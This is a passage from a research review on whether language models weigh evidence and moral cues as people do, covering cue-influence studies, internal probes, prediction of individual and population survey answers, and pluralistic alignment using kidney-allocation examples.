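Newer models can notice a cue perfectly and still ignore it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 scenarios in which sources conflict. In the simplest test, one source supports claim A and another supports claim B. One of them has been right in seven of eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked 13 models which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which claim to accept. Then they swapped the records and left everything else alone. The influence of the record is

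$$\Delta = P(\text{B} \mid \text{B's source has the better record}) - P(\text{B} \mid \text{A's source has the better record})$$

where *P*(B) is the proportion of scenarios in which the model accepts claim B. The table gives this influence in percentage points for seven of the models. It also shows how far two other changes moved their choices: whether reports came from independent observations, and merely the order in which the reports appeared (the size of the effect, in whichever direction).

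| Model | Identified the better source | Influence of the record | Influence of independence | Influence of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 8.2 |

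All seven models could identify the more reliable source. GPT-6 Sol changed its answer every time the records swapped positions, while Qwen3.8-27B never did. When a trusted record made the answer clear, all seven were right at least 96% of the time, so a test with only clear answers would have shown almost no difference between them.

These percentages are not weights in the earlier sense, because the models had to choose one claim or the other. In a forced choice, a cue with a small weight can decide the outcome if the other cues cancel out, and a cue with a larger weight can have no effect if something else outweighs it. For example, independence moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 0.7 points in one set of scenarios and by 42.3 in another, where the evidence had a different structure. The study also included no human comparison, so it can't show which of the models, if any, is most like people.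 But the models differ too much from one another for all of them to weigh cues as people do.

Pointing out a cue that a model had already noticed sometimes helped. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, the influence of the record on Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Laying the facts out as a table added nothing, but a general rule for weighing evidence raised the influence to 64.4 points. The record's influence on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below one point whatever they tried, although the rule made that model more sensitive to independence.

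#### Inside the model

Laubrock looked for information about cues that models represent internally but don't use in their answers. He trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property of a text from the numbers a model computes while processing it, and compared the probes' results with the model's answers. He tested six small open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and a post-trained version, trained further to act as an assistant.

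In one task, the models judged whether short German chat messages came from a student or from an AI. Given one message of each kind, a typical probe would pick out the AI's about 83% of the time. People in a separate experiment achieved 82%. Using the graded preferences behind the post-trained Gemma 3 12B's answers, the figure was only 22% to 28%, depending on the prompt, well below the 50% expected by chance. A general lean towards answering "human" couldn't cause that, because it would affect both messages equally. The model must have treated some signs of AI writing as signs of human writing, or the reverse.

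A lens-model analysis with 34 features of the texts supported this. Here *G* measures how well a model's weights agree with the weights that best identify the true author. For four of the post-trained models, *G* was between −0.49 and −0.61. These models treated long words and nouns as signs of an AI, although both were more typical of the students in this collection. A fifth model, OLMo 2, had a *G* of 0.37.

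However, a probe's success may show only that the information is in the text, not that the model has worked anything out. Word counts, which involve no language model, separated the messages at least as well as the probes did. Laubrock accepts that a probe can't prove a model uses the information the probe finds, and puts more trust in experiments that copied internal states from one version of a model into another. From about the middle of the network onwards, copying the states at the words of the text barely changed the judgments, but copying the states at the question and answer prompt after it carried over much or all of the difference between versions. In some models, how earlier layers processed the text also mattered.

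Post-training can also correct how a model uses a cue. When the base version of a model called Apertus was asked whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true, it tended to choose the false statement of a pair, apparently because it did not account for the "not". A probe of the model's internal activations could still tell true statements from false ones without error. After the first stage of post-training, the model's answers were also all correct.

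Laubrock tested whether training examples set the direction in which a model reads its cues by fine-tuning OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a news article. With the labelled judgments, the model became almost perfect on new articles from the same source and did well on newspaper texts from another. On the chat messages, its accuracy fell from chance to about a third of pairs, although the probes identified the messages' author about as well as before. The features that mark a news article as machine-written apparently mark a chat message as a student's, and the model had learned to weigh those features the same way in both.

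## Whether models can reproduce disagreement and particular people's judgments

A model whose own ratings stay close to the average could still predict how people differ from it. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in predicting disagreement. In one example, four people rated, from −5 to 5, how similar in meaning "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" were. They answered −3, −1, 4 and 5, so the mean of 1.25 was not close to any of their ratings.

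A model might predict only that people disagree strongly about this pair of questions. It might also predict how the answers are distributed, with two people below zero and two near the top of the scale. Or it might predict which person gave which rating. A model could predict the distribution without predicting individuals' ratings, for example by getting all four ratings exactly right but assigning each one to the wrong person.

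### Estimating how much people disagree

Researchers have often asked a model the same question many times and treated the answers as though they came from different people. Dillion and colleagues (2026) compared this method with asking models directly how people's ratings would vary. Four models rated each of the 144 moral scenarios 500 times, at a setting that lets answers vary. The models also estimated either the proportion of people who would choose each score or the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings. The researchers converted each mean and standard deviation into a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale.

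The table shows how much each spread differed from the spread of human ratings. The measure, total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to change for the two spreads to match.

| Model | Repeated ratings | Estimated mean and standard deviation | Estimated proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
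| Qwen-3-32B | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Asking directly worked better for every model, though less clearly for Qwen, which gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. On a second measure, which also counts how far along the scale the answers would have to move, most of the direct methods did no better for Qwen than repeated ratings.

The comparison also put repeated ratings at a disadvantage, because the prompt asked for the model's own view of each scenario, and a person who answered the same question 500 times would presumably give much the same answer each time too. A survey of family values in 32 countries provided a fairer test, because the researchers told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant. GPT-4.1 still described disagreement better than its repeated answers reproduced it. Its estimated proportions were 0.13 away from the worldwide spread of opinion,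 while its repeated answers were 0.52 away.

Models were only moderately good at predicting which moral scenarios divide people most. Their estimates of the standard deviation of human ratings correlated with the actual values at 0.32 for GPT-3.5, 0.35 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.53 for GPT-5. Some of this correlation may come from predicting the mean, since ratings vary less near the ends of the scale. GPT-5 also reported less confidence in its own rating when people disagreed more, with a correlation of −0.44. But its confidence was practically unrelated to its error, measured as the distance between its rating and the human mean (−0.02).

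Newer models can get closer to the real spread of people's answers, at least on surveys. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports distances of about 0.06 on opinion surveys for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and of 0.03 to 0.04 on a set of new questions, after the models had seen a few examples. Survey questions may be easier than moral scenarios, so these figures don't show how much models have improved since GPT-5.

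Even if a model perfectly reproduced the spread of ratings for every item, we still wouldn't know which policies people use to judge. In the wheel-nut example, half of the raters condemn only the mechanic's accident and the other half condemn only the neighbour's failed attempt. The spread for each case would be the same if half condemned both acts and the rest condemned neither. Raters disagree about what makes an act wrong in the first scenario, but about how severe to be in the second. Distinguishing the two requires each person's ratings across several cases.

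### Predicting who gave which answer

The 2025 competition scored these abilities separately. One task was to predict the spread of labels for each item, and the other was to predict each rater's label. Leonardelli and colleagues supplied four datasets, on sarcasm, irony in nine languages, paraphrases such as the alien questions, and whether one sentence follows from another. Fifteen teams took part, and 11 tried to predict individual raters' labels.

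Some teams predicted each rater's labels first, then combined them to get the spread. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave a language model ten examples of each rater's labels and had it label new items as that rater would. They report that this predicted individuals' labels well and that the combined predictions gave competitive spreads. Another team trained a model further on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement, then put as many of a rater's past labels as possible into the prompt.

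A third team tested whether extra computation helps, as it does in mathematics. Averaging several predictions, or taking a vote among them, reliably improved the results. Picking the best of several predictions helps in mathematics but did not help here, perhaps because a good prediction of someone's sense of irony is harder to recognise than a valid proof.

A good score on the individual task does not mean that a system could tell raters apart. The organisers measured how far each prediction was from the rater's answer, and a system can keep that distance small by predicting the same typical answer to an item for every rater. Comparing systems with the competition's two baselines doesn't rule this out, because neither baseline used the average answer to each item. One guessed at random, and the other gave every item the most common label in the training data.

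### Why a pooled correlation can mislead

Correlations computed over many people and items at once have the same weakness. Suppose Carla and Dan rate three acts from −4 to 4.

| Act | Carla | Dan | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting fire to a hall | −4 | −2 | −3 |
| Flooding a house by accident | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Giving a stranger a coat | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The item-mean predictor gives both Carla and Dan the mean rating for each act. Across all six ratings, its predictions correlate with the real ones at 0.93, although it contains no information about either person. A second predictor swaps Carla's and Dan's ratings. It gets every difference between them wrong, but its correlation is still 0.71. Both correlations are high because most of the variation in the six ratings is between arson and kindness, which both predictors get right.

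Subtracting each act's mean from both the ratings and the predictions shows what a predictor captures about individuals. The second predictor's correlation then falls to −1. The item-mean predictor's correlation is undefined, because it predicts no differences between people.

When each item's mean rating is used to predict individual ratings, the pooled correlation is the square root of the share of variance that comes from differences between items. In the study by Leder and colleagues, this correlation would be about 0.67 for the men's faces but only 0.40 for the abstract artworks, so the same correlation with individual ratings can be poor for one set of items and impressive for another.

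This affects the persona test by Dillion and colleagues, in which Llama-3.3-70B played 16,000 real participants from 32 countries based on their demographic details. The researchers compared 547,419 of its answers with what those people had said and found a correlation of 0.28 across all people and all 36 questions. They got 0.28 again when they computed a correlation across the questions for each person and averaged the results. Neither calculation removes the questions' averages, which Llama predicted with some success. Its predicted country averages had a correlation of 0.50 with the real ones. Some of the 0.28 may therefore come from predicting that people everywhere agree with some statements more than others. But errors in the predicted averages would lower the correlation, so 0.28 is not an upper limit on what the model captured about individuals.

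### Digital twins

Computing a separate correlation for each question, across the people who answered it, avoids the problem. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, a test of models that imitate specific people. Each "twin" was GPT-4.1 given one American's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, thinking and economic preferences. The Americans and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job.

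The twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of their human counterparts. Twins given only 14 demographic facts reached 0.15. With no personal information, the model still reached 0.08, because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.

The accuracy scores look much better, but the full twins barely beat the model given only demographic facts. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale. The full twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for the model with only demographic facts, 0.734 for the model with no personal information, and 0.629 for random answers. Peng and colleagues explain how a twin can get better at ranking people without getting more accurate. If two similar people rate their lack of control over their lives 2 and 4, a model with only demographic facts might predict 3 for both, while a full twin might predict 3 and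 5. The full twin gets the order right, but both models miss each rating by one point.

The twins also differed too little from one another. Their answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were also closer to those the model gave without personal information than to those of the people they were supposed to imitate.

### Comparing models with the item-mean predictor

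If a model without personal information does nearly as well as a twin, predicting each item's mean answer might do as well or better. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) tested this in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. They first reviewed 52 studies that used language models in place of people. Only six had compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none reported how well the item mean would have done.

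Ahn and colleagues then reanalysed four public datasets: the new studies from Peng and colleagues; Twin-2K-500, the earlier survey from which the twins came; an American election survey; and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. For each participant, the item-mean predictor used other participants' average answer to the same question.

| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean predictor's accuracy | Variance explained in departures from the mean |
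|---|---|---|---|---|
| New studies of the twins | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

(The accuracy scores run from 0 to 100 but use different definitions, so they are comparable only within a row.)

The item-mean predictor beat the model every time. The models predicted the means fairly well, with correlations of 0.774 across the 133 questions from the new studies and 0.69 across the 49 from Twin-2K-500. They mostly missed how each person differed from the mean. The last column shows how well they predicted these differences, after subtracting the human mean for each question from both people's answers and the models' predictions.

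The comparison is unfair to the models in one respect, because the item-mean predictor used other people's answers to the question and the models usually did not. The predictor also can't be used on a question that nobody has answered yet. It is still the right baseline for deciding whether an accuracy of 76 is evidence that a model captures individuals, because a predictor that treats everyone alike gets 77.

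GPT-4.1's slight success in predicting how people departed from the mean was specific to those individuals. When Ahn and colleagues paired each participant in the new studies with predictions made for someone else, the 4.4% fell to at most 0.04% in 10,000 attempts.

#### Error or lasting differences?

Poor predictions of individuals would be understandable if people's departures from the mean were mostly error. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered its questions twice, about four weeks apart, so this can be tested for those questions. Ahn and colleagues split the variance in people's departures from the mean much as the wheel-nut ratings were split earlier. Momentary error made up 38.8%, a general tendency to answer high or low made up 6.4%, and lasting personal reactions to particular questions made up the remaining 54.8%.

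GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a third of the variance in people's general tendencies but only a tenth of the variance in their personal patterns. A person's own earlier answers, which the model never saw, recovered 58% of the variance in personal patterns, so most of what the model missed there was predictable.

The gap is wide even when measured by correlations, though shares of variance make it look larger. The model's predicted departures correlated with people's actual ones at about 0.23, while people's departures on the two occasions correlated with each other at 0.61.

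#### Why richer personas helped so little

More personal information improved the predictions. In the new studies, they explained 0.1% of the variance with no personal information, 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record of earlier answers. No other model or prompt that Ahn and colleagues examined did better, including GPT-5 (2.2%), Gemini 3 Pro (2.8%) and versions that had the model reason step by step first.

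One explanation is that a persona describes a person in general terms, while most lasting differences concern particular questions. It is hard to predict whether someone dislikes coriander from their age and personality, for example. The results from Twin-2K-500 fit this idea. The model's predictions of personal patterns accounted for 13.4% of the variance in people's departures from the mean on ten questions about which policies they supported, but 0.4% on 29 questions unrelated to those policies, although the lasting patterns in people's answers were about the same size in both sets. In the election survey, too, GPT-3 predicted ideology and party far better than patriotism, for which it explained almost nothing.

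But the models also failed to use information they had. Ahn and colleagues fitted an ordinary regression to the same personal records, using other participants' answers to estimate how the records relate to each question. It explained 9.0% of the variance in the new studies and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models. The records therefore contained more information about these people than the models' predictions reflected, though a model without other participants' answers might not have been able to match the regression.

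Policy support is probably closer to moral judgment than most of the other questions, which is a reason to expect somewhat better results for moral scenarios. None of the four datasets tests that directly.

#### Training on people's own answers

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on people's answers made its predictions more varied but worse at matching the right people. In the new studies, the predictions' typical standard deviation rose from 63% of the human figure to 93%, while the share of variance that came from predicting personal patterns fell from 4.3% to 1.7%. In Twin-2K-500, similar fine-tuning of GPT-4.1-mini reduced that share from 5.7% to 0.5%. The fine-tuned twins disagreed with one another about as much as people do, but their disagreements mostly didn't match those of their human counterparts.

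On SocSci210, fine-tuning helped only for studies in the training data. One fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of the variance in departures from the mean for those studies and 0.7% for new ones. GPT-4o-mini, without this fine-tuning, explained 1.8% for the new studies.

### Two-hour interviews

The best evidence that models can predict individuals comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI voice interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life, family, work and views on society. The participants also took surveys and played economic games for real money, and they repeated everything except the interview two weeks later. A language model then answered as each participant. The 2024 version of the study became well known for a score of 85%, and a 2026 revision repeated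 the test with Claude Opus 5.5.

The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes on matters such as politics, religion and family.

| Prediction based on | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
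| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts hardly improved on guessing the most common answer, as one would expect from the studies of twins, but the interviews and survey answers improved on it by a wide margin. The simulation given both agreed with its human counterpart on 73% of answers and with a simulation that had no personal information on 64%. The simulation given demographic facts agreed more with the impersonal simulation (75%) than with the person (61%).

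#### Scoring against a person's own consistency

The 85% in the original study was the model's accuracy divided by how accurately participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later, not the share of answers the model got right. Dividing this way is sensible, because no model should have to predict answers that people don't repeat. On the 2026 figures, the combined simulation scores 72.8/79.5, or about 92%.

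The trouble is that the most common answer, which ignores the person entirely, scores 59.3/79.5, or about 75%. In Twin-2K-500, the same kind of score gives the language model 89% and the item-mean predictor 93%, so an apparently excellent result was worse than treating everyone alike. A more informative score measures how much of the distance between the baseline and the person's own consistency a model covers:

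$$\frac{72.8-59.3}{79.5-59.3} \approx 0.67$$

By this measure, the interview and survey answers together covered about two thirds of the distance, and demographic facts covered about 5%. The first result is a real success in predicting individuals, and predicting the most common answer for everyone can't explain it.

However, a model can predict a person's answers more often than the person repeats them. In the kidney choice that split people almost evenly, two answers from the same person would match only about three times in four, but a model that always predicted the person's usual answer would be right 86% of the time. A simulation that reached 79.5% might therefore still miss some lasting differences between people.

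#### Why the results differ

Park and colleagues' results differ so much from Ahn and colleagues' partly because the two studies gave their simulations different kinds of information. To predict one attitude in the General Social Survey, the simulation with survey answers could use the person's other attitudes from the same survey. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten, even after the researchers had removed questions that overlapped with the interview. Ahn and colleagues' twins instead had to predict, for example, opinions about a company's hiring software from personality tests and economic preferences. Claude Opus 5.5 is also much newer than any model Ahn and colleagues examined, and the two studies don't show how much that contributed to the difference.

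Fine-tuning worked better here as well. The score of an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 69.0% to 75.2% after training on other participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the same questions whose answers it had to predict. This makes the test more like the familiar studies in SocSci210 than the new ones.

The economic games show that the simulations' success depends on the subject. The combined simulation's choices missed people's real ones by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions from demographic facts missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21, so there was room for better predictions, but two hours of conversation did not help to make them. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them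 when money or reputation is involved.

Predicting a person's answers is also different from reacting to cues as that person does. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments that each changed one feature of a situation, such as whether someone had caused harm on purpose, and measured the effect on people's responses. The five effects had almost the same order of size in the combined simulations as in people, with a correlation of 0.92. But relative to the spread of answers, the simulations' effects were typically 4.9 times as large as people's, and the demographic version's were 8.2 times as large, partly because the simulated people varied too little. Each participant saw only one version of each experiment, so the results can't show whether any one simulation responded to the change as its human counterpart would have.

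## Whether alignment should aim at the average, at individuals or at neither

A developer who could predict everyone's judgments perfectly would still have to decide whose judgments an AI system should follow. People who agree on the evidence so far can disagree about that, because the answer depends on what the system is for.

Kidney transplants make a good test case because there are too few kidneys for the patients who need them, and researchers have studied how people would choose. Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to choose between two patients. Patient A would gain 10 years of life from a transplant, has one dependent, has waited five years and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents, has waited three years and is obese, but could work more hours afterwards. Participants split 53% to 47% in favour of A.

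In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) gave 20 people in the United States a version of the choice and asked for their reasons. Twelve chose A, but they didn't all agree on what mattered. One thought ten more years might let a child grow up before losing a parent. Another decided by waiting time because the other considerations seemed to cancel out. One participant who chose B did so for the extra years of life.

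### One answer for everyone

A hospital can't give one kidney to two patients, so it needs a single rule. There is a good case for basing that rule on the average, because no one's private priorities should override everyone else's. Averaging also removes careless mistakes, and it cancels partiality when people are partial in different directions. Three of the interviewees worried about their own partiality, such as valuing dependents because they are parents themselves, and hoped that a computer would be more objective. But averaging doesn't cancel a partiality that most people share, such as a bias toward patients with dependents on a panel made up mostly of parents.

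Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, built a rule of this kind. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Algorithms already arrange as many transplants as possible, but when several arrangements reach the maximum, something has to break the tie. Freedman and colleagues had 289 people compare eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. The researchers then gave each type of patient a score, *p*, chosen to make this formula fit the participants' choices as closely as possible:

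$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}$$

A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, the same person with cancer in remission scored 0.24, and a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank scored 0.07.

In simulations, about 62% of patients found a match whether or not the scores broke the ties, but the scores changed which patients matched. The most favoured type of patient matched nearly twice as often as the least favoured, and almost all of the difference was among patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type.

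The exact scores hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced them with evenly spaced scores in the same order, the matches stayed almost the same. To break ties, a model therefore needs only to rank patients as the average does, which is what a high correlation comes closest to establishing. (Freedman and colleagues declined to use the scores to decide whether one favoured patient should outweigh two others, because their survey had not asked about that.)

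But a ranking can be very close to the average and still come from an objectionable rule. Suppose a rule ranks patients by age, considers drinking only when ages are equal, and considers cancer only when both are equal. Its rank correlation with the participants' order of the eight patients is 0.98, because it reverses only one neighbouring pair: a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank and a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission. The fitted scores imply that about two thirds of people would choose the older patient, whereas the rule would always choose the younger one.

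When Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave models the same 28 choices in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, some behaved much like this. Two DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always favoured the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' age or health. Yet every model matched people's judgments about the two most and two least deserving patients. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may trade off the cues more flexibly.

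### What the average leaves out

Researchers can exclude a concern before they average any judgments. To choose which attributes to study, Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people which ones should and should not count. Eighteen said that dependents should count and five said that they should not. The researchers kept only the three most popular attributes, which had between 44 and 80 supporters each, so the final scores give no weight to a patient's children. In the interviews, where interviewers could raise attributes that people had not mentioned, at least 12 of the 20 participants thought dependents mattered. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that people may not think of an attribute they would accept if asked directly, and they present their scores only as a demonstration of the method.

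The average also depends on who answers and how the question is asked. *Attitudes, knowledge, and preferences of the Israeli public* reports that 71.5% of respondents had no preference between a 30-year-old and a 45-year-old with a similar prognosis. *Israeli Medical Experts’ Knowledge, Attitudes, and Preferences in Allocating Donor Organs* reports 84% among specialists. Both groups cared most about prognosis and waiting time, and the experts' preferences differed from Israel's policy. These results don't contradict the American one, because Freedman's participants had to choose someone and the age gap was 40 years rather than 15. Still, a designer could give age a heavy weight based on the American survey and almost none based on the Israeli ones.

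Even with the panel settled, the plain average is only one way to combine its members' views. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe tests that model each member of a jury separately and then combine how satisfied they are. If *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s satisfaction with a result, one family of formulas is

$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

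With *α* = 0 this is the ordinary average. As *α* grows, the least satisfied people count for more, until only the worst-off person matters. Suppose one allocation rule satisfies eight people at 9 out of 10 and two people at 1, while another satisfies all ten at 7. The first rule has the higher ordinary average, 7.4 to 7. With *α* = 1, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, the second rule scores higher, 7 to 5.8. Choosing *α* is a moral choice that rating data cannot settle, and people who use the plain average have made it too. The formula also assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's, which Sorensen and colleagues admit may be false.

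### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues object that standard training fits models to an averaged preference and treats the variation around it as noise. They distinguish three ways a model could reflect people's differences instead, each requiring a different kind of match with human judgments.

Overton pluralism means giving all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer is reasonable if there is some inconclusive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Asked about the two patients, such a model would give the case for A, based on dependents and waiting time, and the case for B, based on years of life. It has to match the range of people's answers. Rating the two claims equal would match the average but leave out both arguments. *Overton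 Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to answer this way. The approach suits advice, although it can make a fringe view seem more credible than it is, and it doesn't decide which patient gets the kidney.

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a population does, so a model would choose A about 53 times in 100. This is useful for simulating a survey, but using it to allocate kidneys would amount to a weighted lottery, in which two identical pairs of patients could get opposite decisions. Training a model to be an assistant also seems to make its spread of answers less like the population's. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between models' and Americans' answers to survey questions, where 0 means identical proportions. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the distance was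 0.37 before that training and 0.53 after.

Steerable pluralism means that a model adopts a perspective someone specifies, such as that of a culture, a school of philosophy or an organisation. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also includes personalisation to a single user. The cue weights matter most here, because a user who asks for a perspective wants the model to apply it to new cases, and agreement on old verdicts does little to guarantee that it will.

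### Acting for one person

A member of a hospital committee might have an AI assistant draft her votes on kidney cases. She presumably wants it to weigh waiting time and dependents as she does, since a draft based on the average judgment would misrepresent her vote. One interviewee worried that AI systems "don't think like me".

Models of individuals seem to capture something that pooled models miss. For *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues collected kidney choices from 404 people, each over at least three sessions. Small models trained on one person's choices predicted that person's other choices better than a language model trained on everyone's choices together. Pooling may not be the only reason the language model did worse, because it was GPT-2, which is old and works differently from the individual models. Dickerson and colleagues, however, could not recover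 individuals' preferences by showing a model a few examples of each person's choices.

People's choices also change between sessions, so the assistant's designer has to decide which choices it should follow. In two groups that made up about half of the 404 participants, people tended to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. The assistant should copy their earlier choices if they were getting tired, but their later ones if they were working out what they cared about. Choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well. Reasons can change too, and four of the 20 interviewees revised an opinion while explaining it.

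#### Weights that nobody should copy

A person or an organisation may also have weights that are stable but unjust. One example is the German lender that Weller and Barkett compared with five models, expressing each cue's relative weight as its share of the whole policy.

| Cue | Lender | Models, on average | Models after reading the lender's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
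| Foreign-worker status | 0.13 | 0.11 | lower in four models, unchanged in one |

In the lender's policy, sex and marital status counted as much as housing (0.16) and almost as much as length of employment (0.17). These shares measure how strongly each cue counted, not whom it favoured.

Training against discrimination is one possible reason the models did not copy these weights. Weller and Barkett also consider that models may be unable to adopt an arbitrary policy, or that a short written description may convey too little of it. The models did copy more of the lender's use of ordinary signs of risk, but this is weak evidence for the effect of training because the weights are shares of a total, so a larger weight on the applicant's checking account leaves less for everything else. A better test would be whether models also fail to copy an equally arbitrary weight on a harmless cue.

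Whatever the cause, a perfect match with this lender would be a fault. Weller and Barkett conclude that people can use the same comparison of weights to calibrate a model to a policy worth copying or to audit a policy that may not be worth copying. The weights don't show which use is appropriate, so anyone who aims to match a person's or an organisation's judgments needs an outside limit, such as anti-discrimination law. Matching the average requires one too, because a whole population can share a prejudice.

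### Competence in place of agreement

In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that matching anyone's verdicts is the wrong goal. They surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard such as crowdworkers' answers. Only 33 asked for reasons, 23 tested whether models could weigh the morally relevant features of a case, and 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. None checked whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict.

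Their main argument is that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, so there is usually no correct answer for an average to estimate. Combined judgments can also be incoherent. Suppose three committee members rank three patients, the first in the order A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so a system that followed the majority could not rank the patients consistently. Freedman's scores avoid this problem because each patient has a single number. But other ways of combining the same choices may produce a different order, and Snoswell and colleagues see no neutral way to pick among them.

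They would rather ask a model to be reasonable, as people ask of one another. A reasonable judge reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. Either patient would probably be an acceptable choice for the kidney. A system would fall short if it chose A because of the dependent and then ignored dependents in the next similar case, or if it overlooked an important fact in a long medical file, much as some models did when Kilov and colleagues mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones.

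Competence may also include recognising a hard case. When Dickerson and colleagues let people and models flip a coin instead of choosing between two patients, people flipped far more often than models did. Training on people's choices made models flip more often, but often in different cases from the person. Over 60% of the trained models' flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models did not flip in over three quarters of the cases where the person had.

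Some newer tests score the reasoning itself. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from Lazar's MINT Lab, describes one called MoReBench, for which experts wrote 23,018 criteria to judge reasoning about 1,000 scenarios. Models met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning.

Snoswell and colleagues are persuasive about contested cases, where agreement with a narrow majority is little evidence in a model's favour. But their approach still leaves open whose judgment counts. Somebody has to decide which verdicts are acceptable and which reasons are adequate, and in MoReBench experts do. Two systems could also meet all four conditions and still disagree about every contested kidney allocation. For such cases, Snoswell and colleagues want the users or the community to steer the system, which again requires choosing between individual and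 shared weights. Competence is therefore better treated as a requirement for any system, whichever people it follows.

### The test that each aim calls for

The high correlations with mean ratings are most relevant to the first aim in this table, but even for that aim, the pairs in which cues conflict need a separate check.

| Aim | Task in the kidney case | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A public rule for breaking ties | Rank patients as a named panel does on average | The order of the patients, especially where cues conflict |
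| A public rule for wider trade-offs | Decide, for example, whether one patient outweighs two | The panel's average cue weights, and how minorities fare under them |
| An adviser | Explain the case for each patient | Coverage of the answers and reasons that people find reasonable |
| A simulation of the public | Predict how many people would choose A | The spread of answers to each question |
| A delegate | Vote as one committee member would | That person's cue weights, on new and repeated cases, within legal limits |
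| A competent judge | Find what matters in a full medical file and justify a choice | Attention to relevant facts, consistency across similar cases, and whether the stated reasons produced the verdict |

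## Stricter tests of whether a model shares people's judgment

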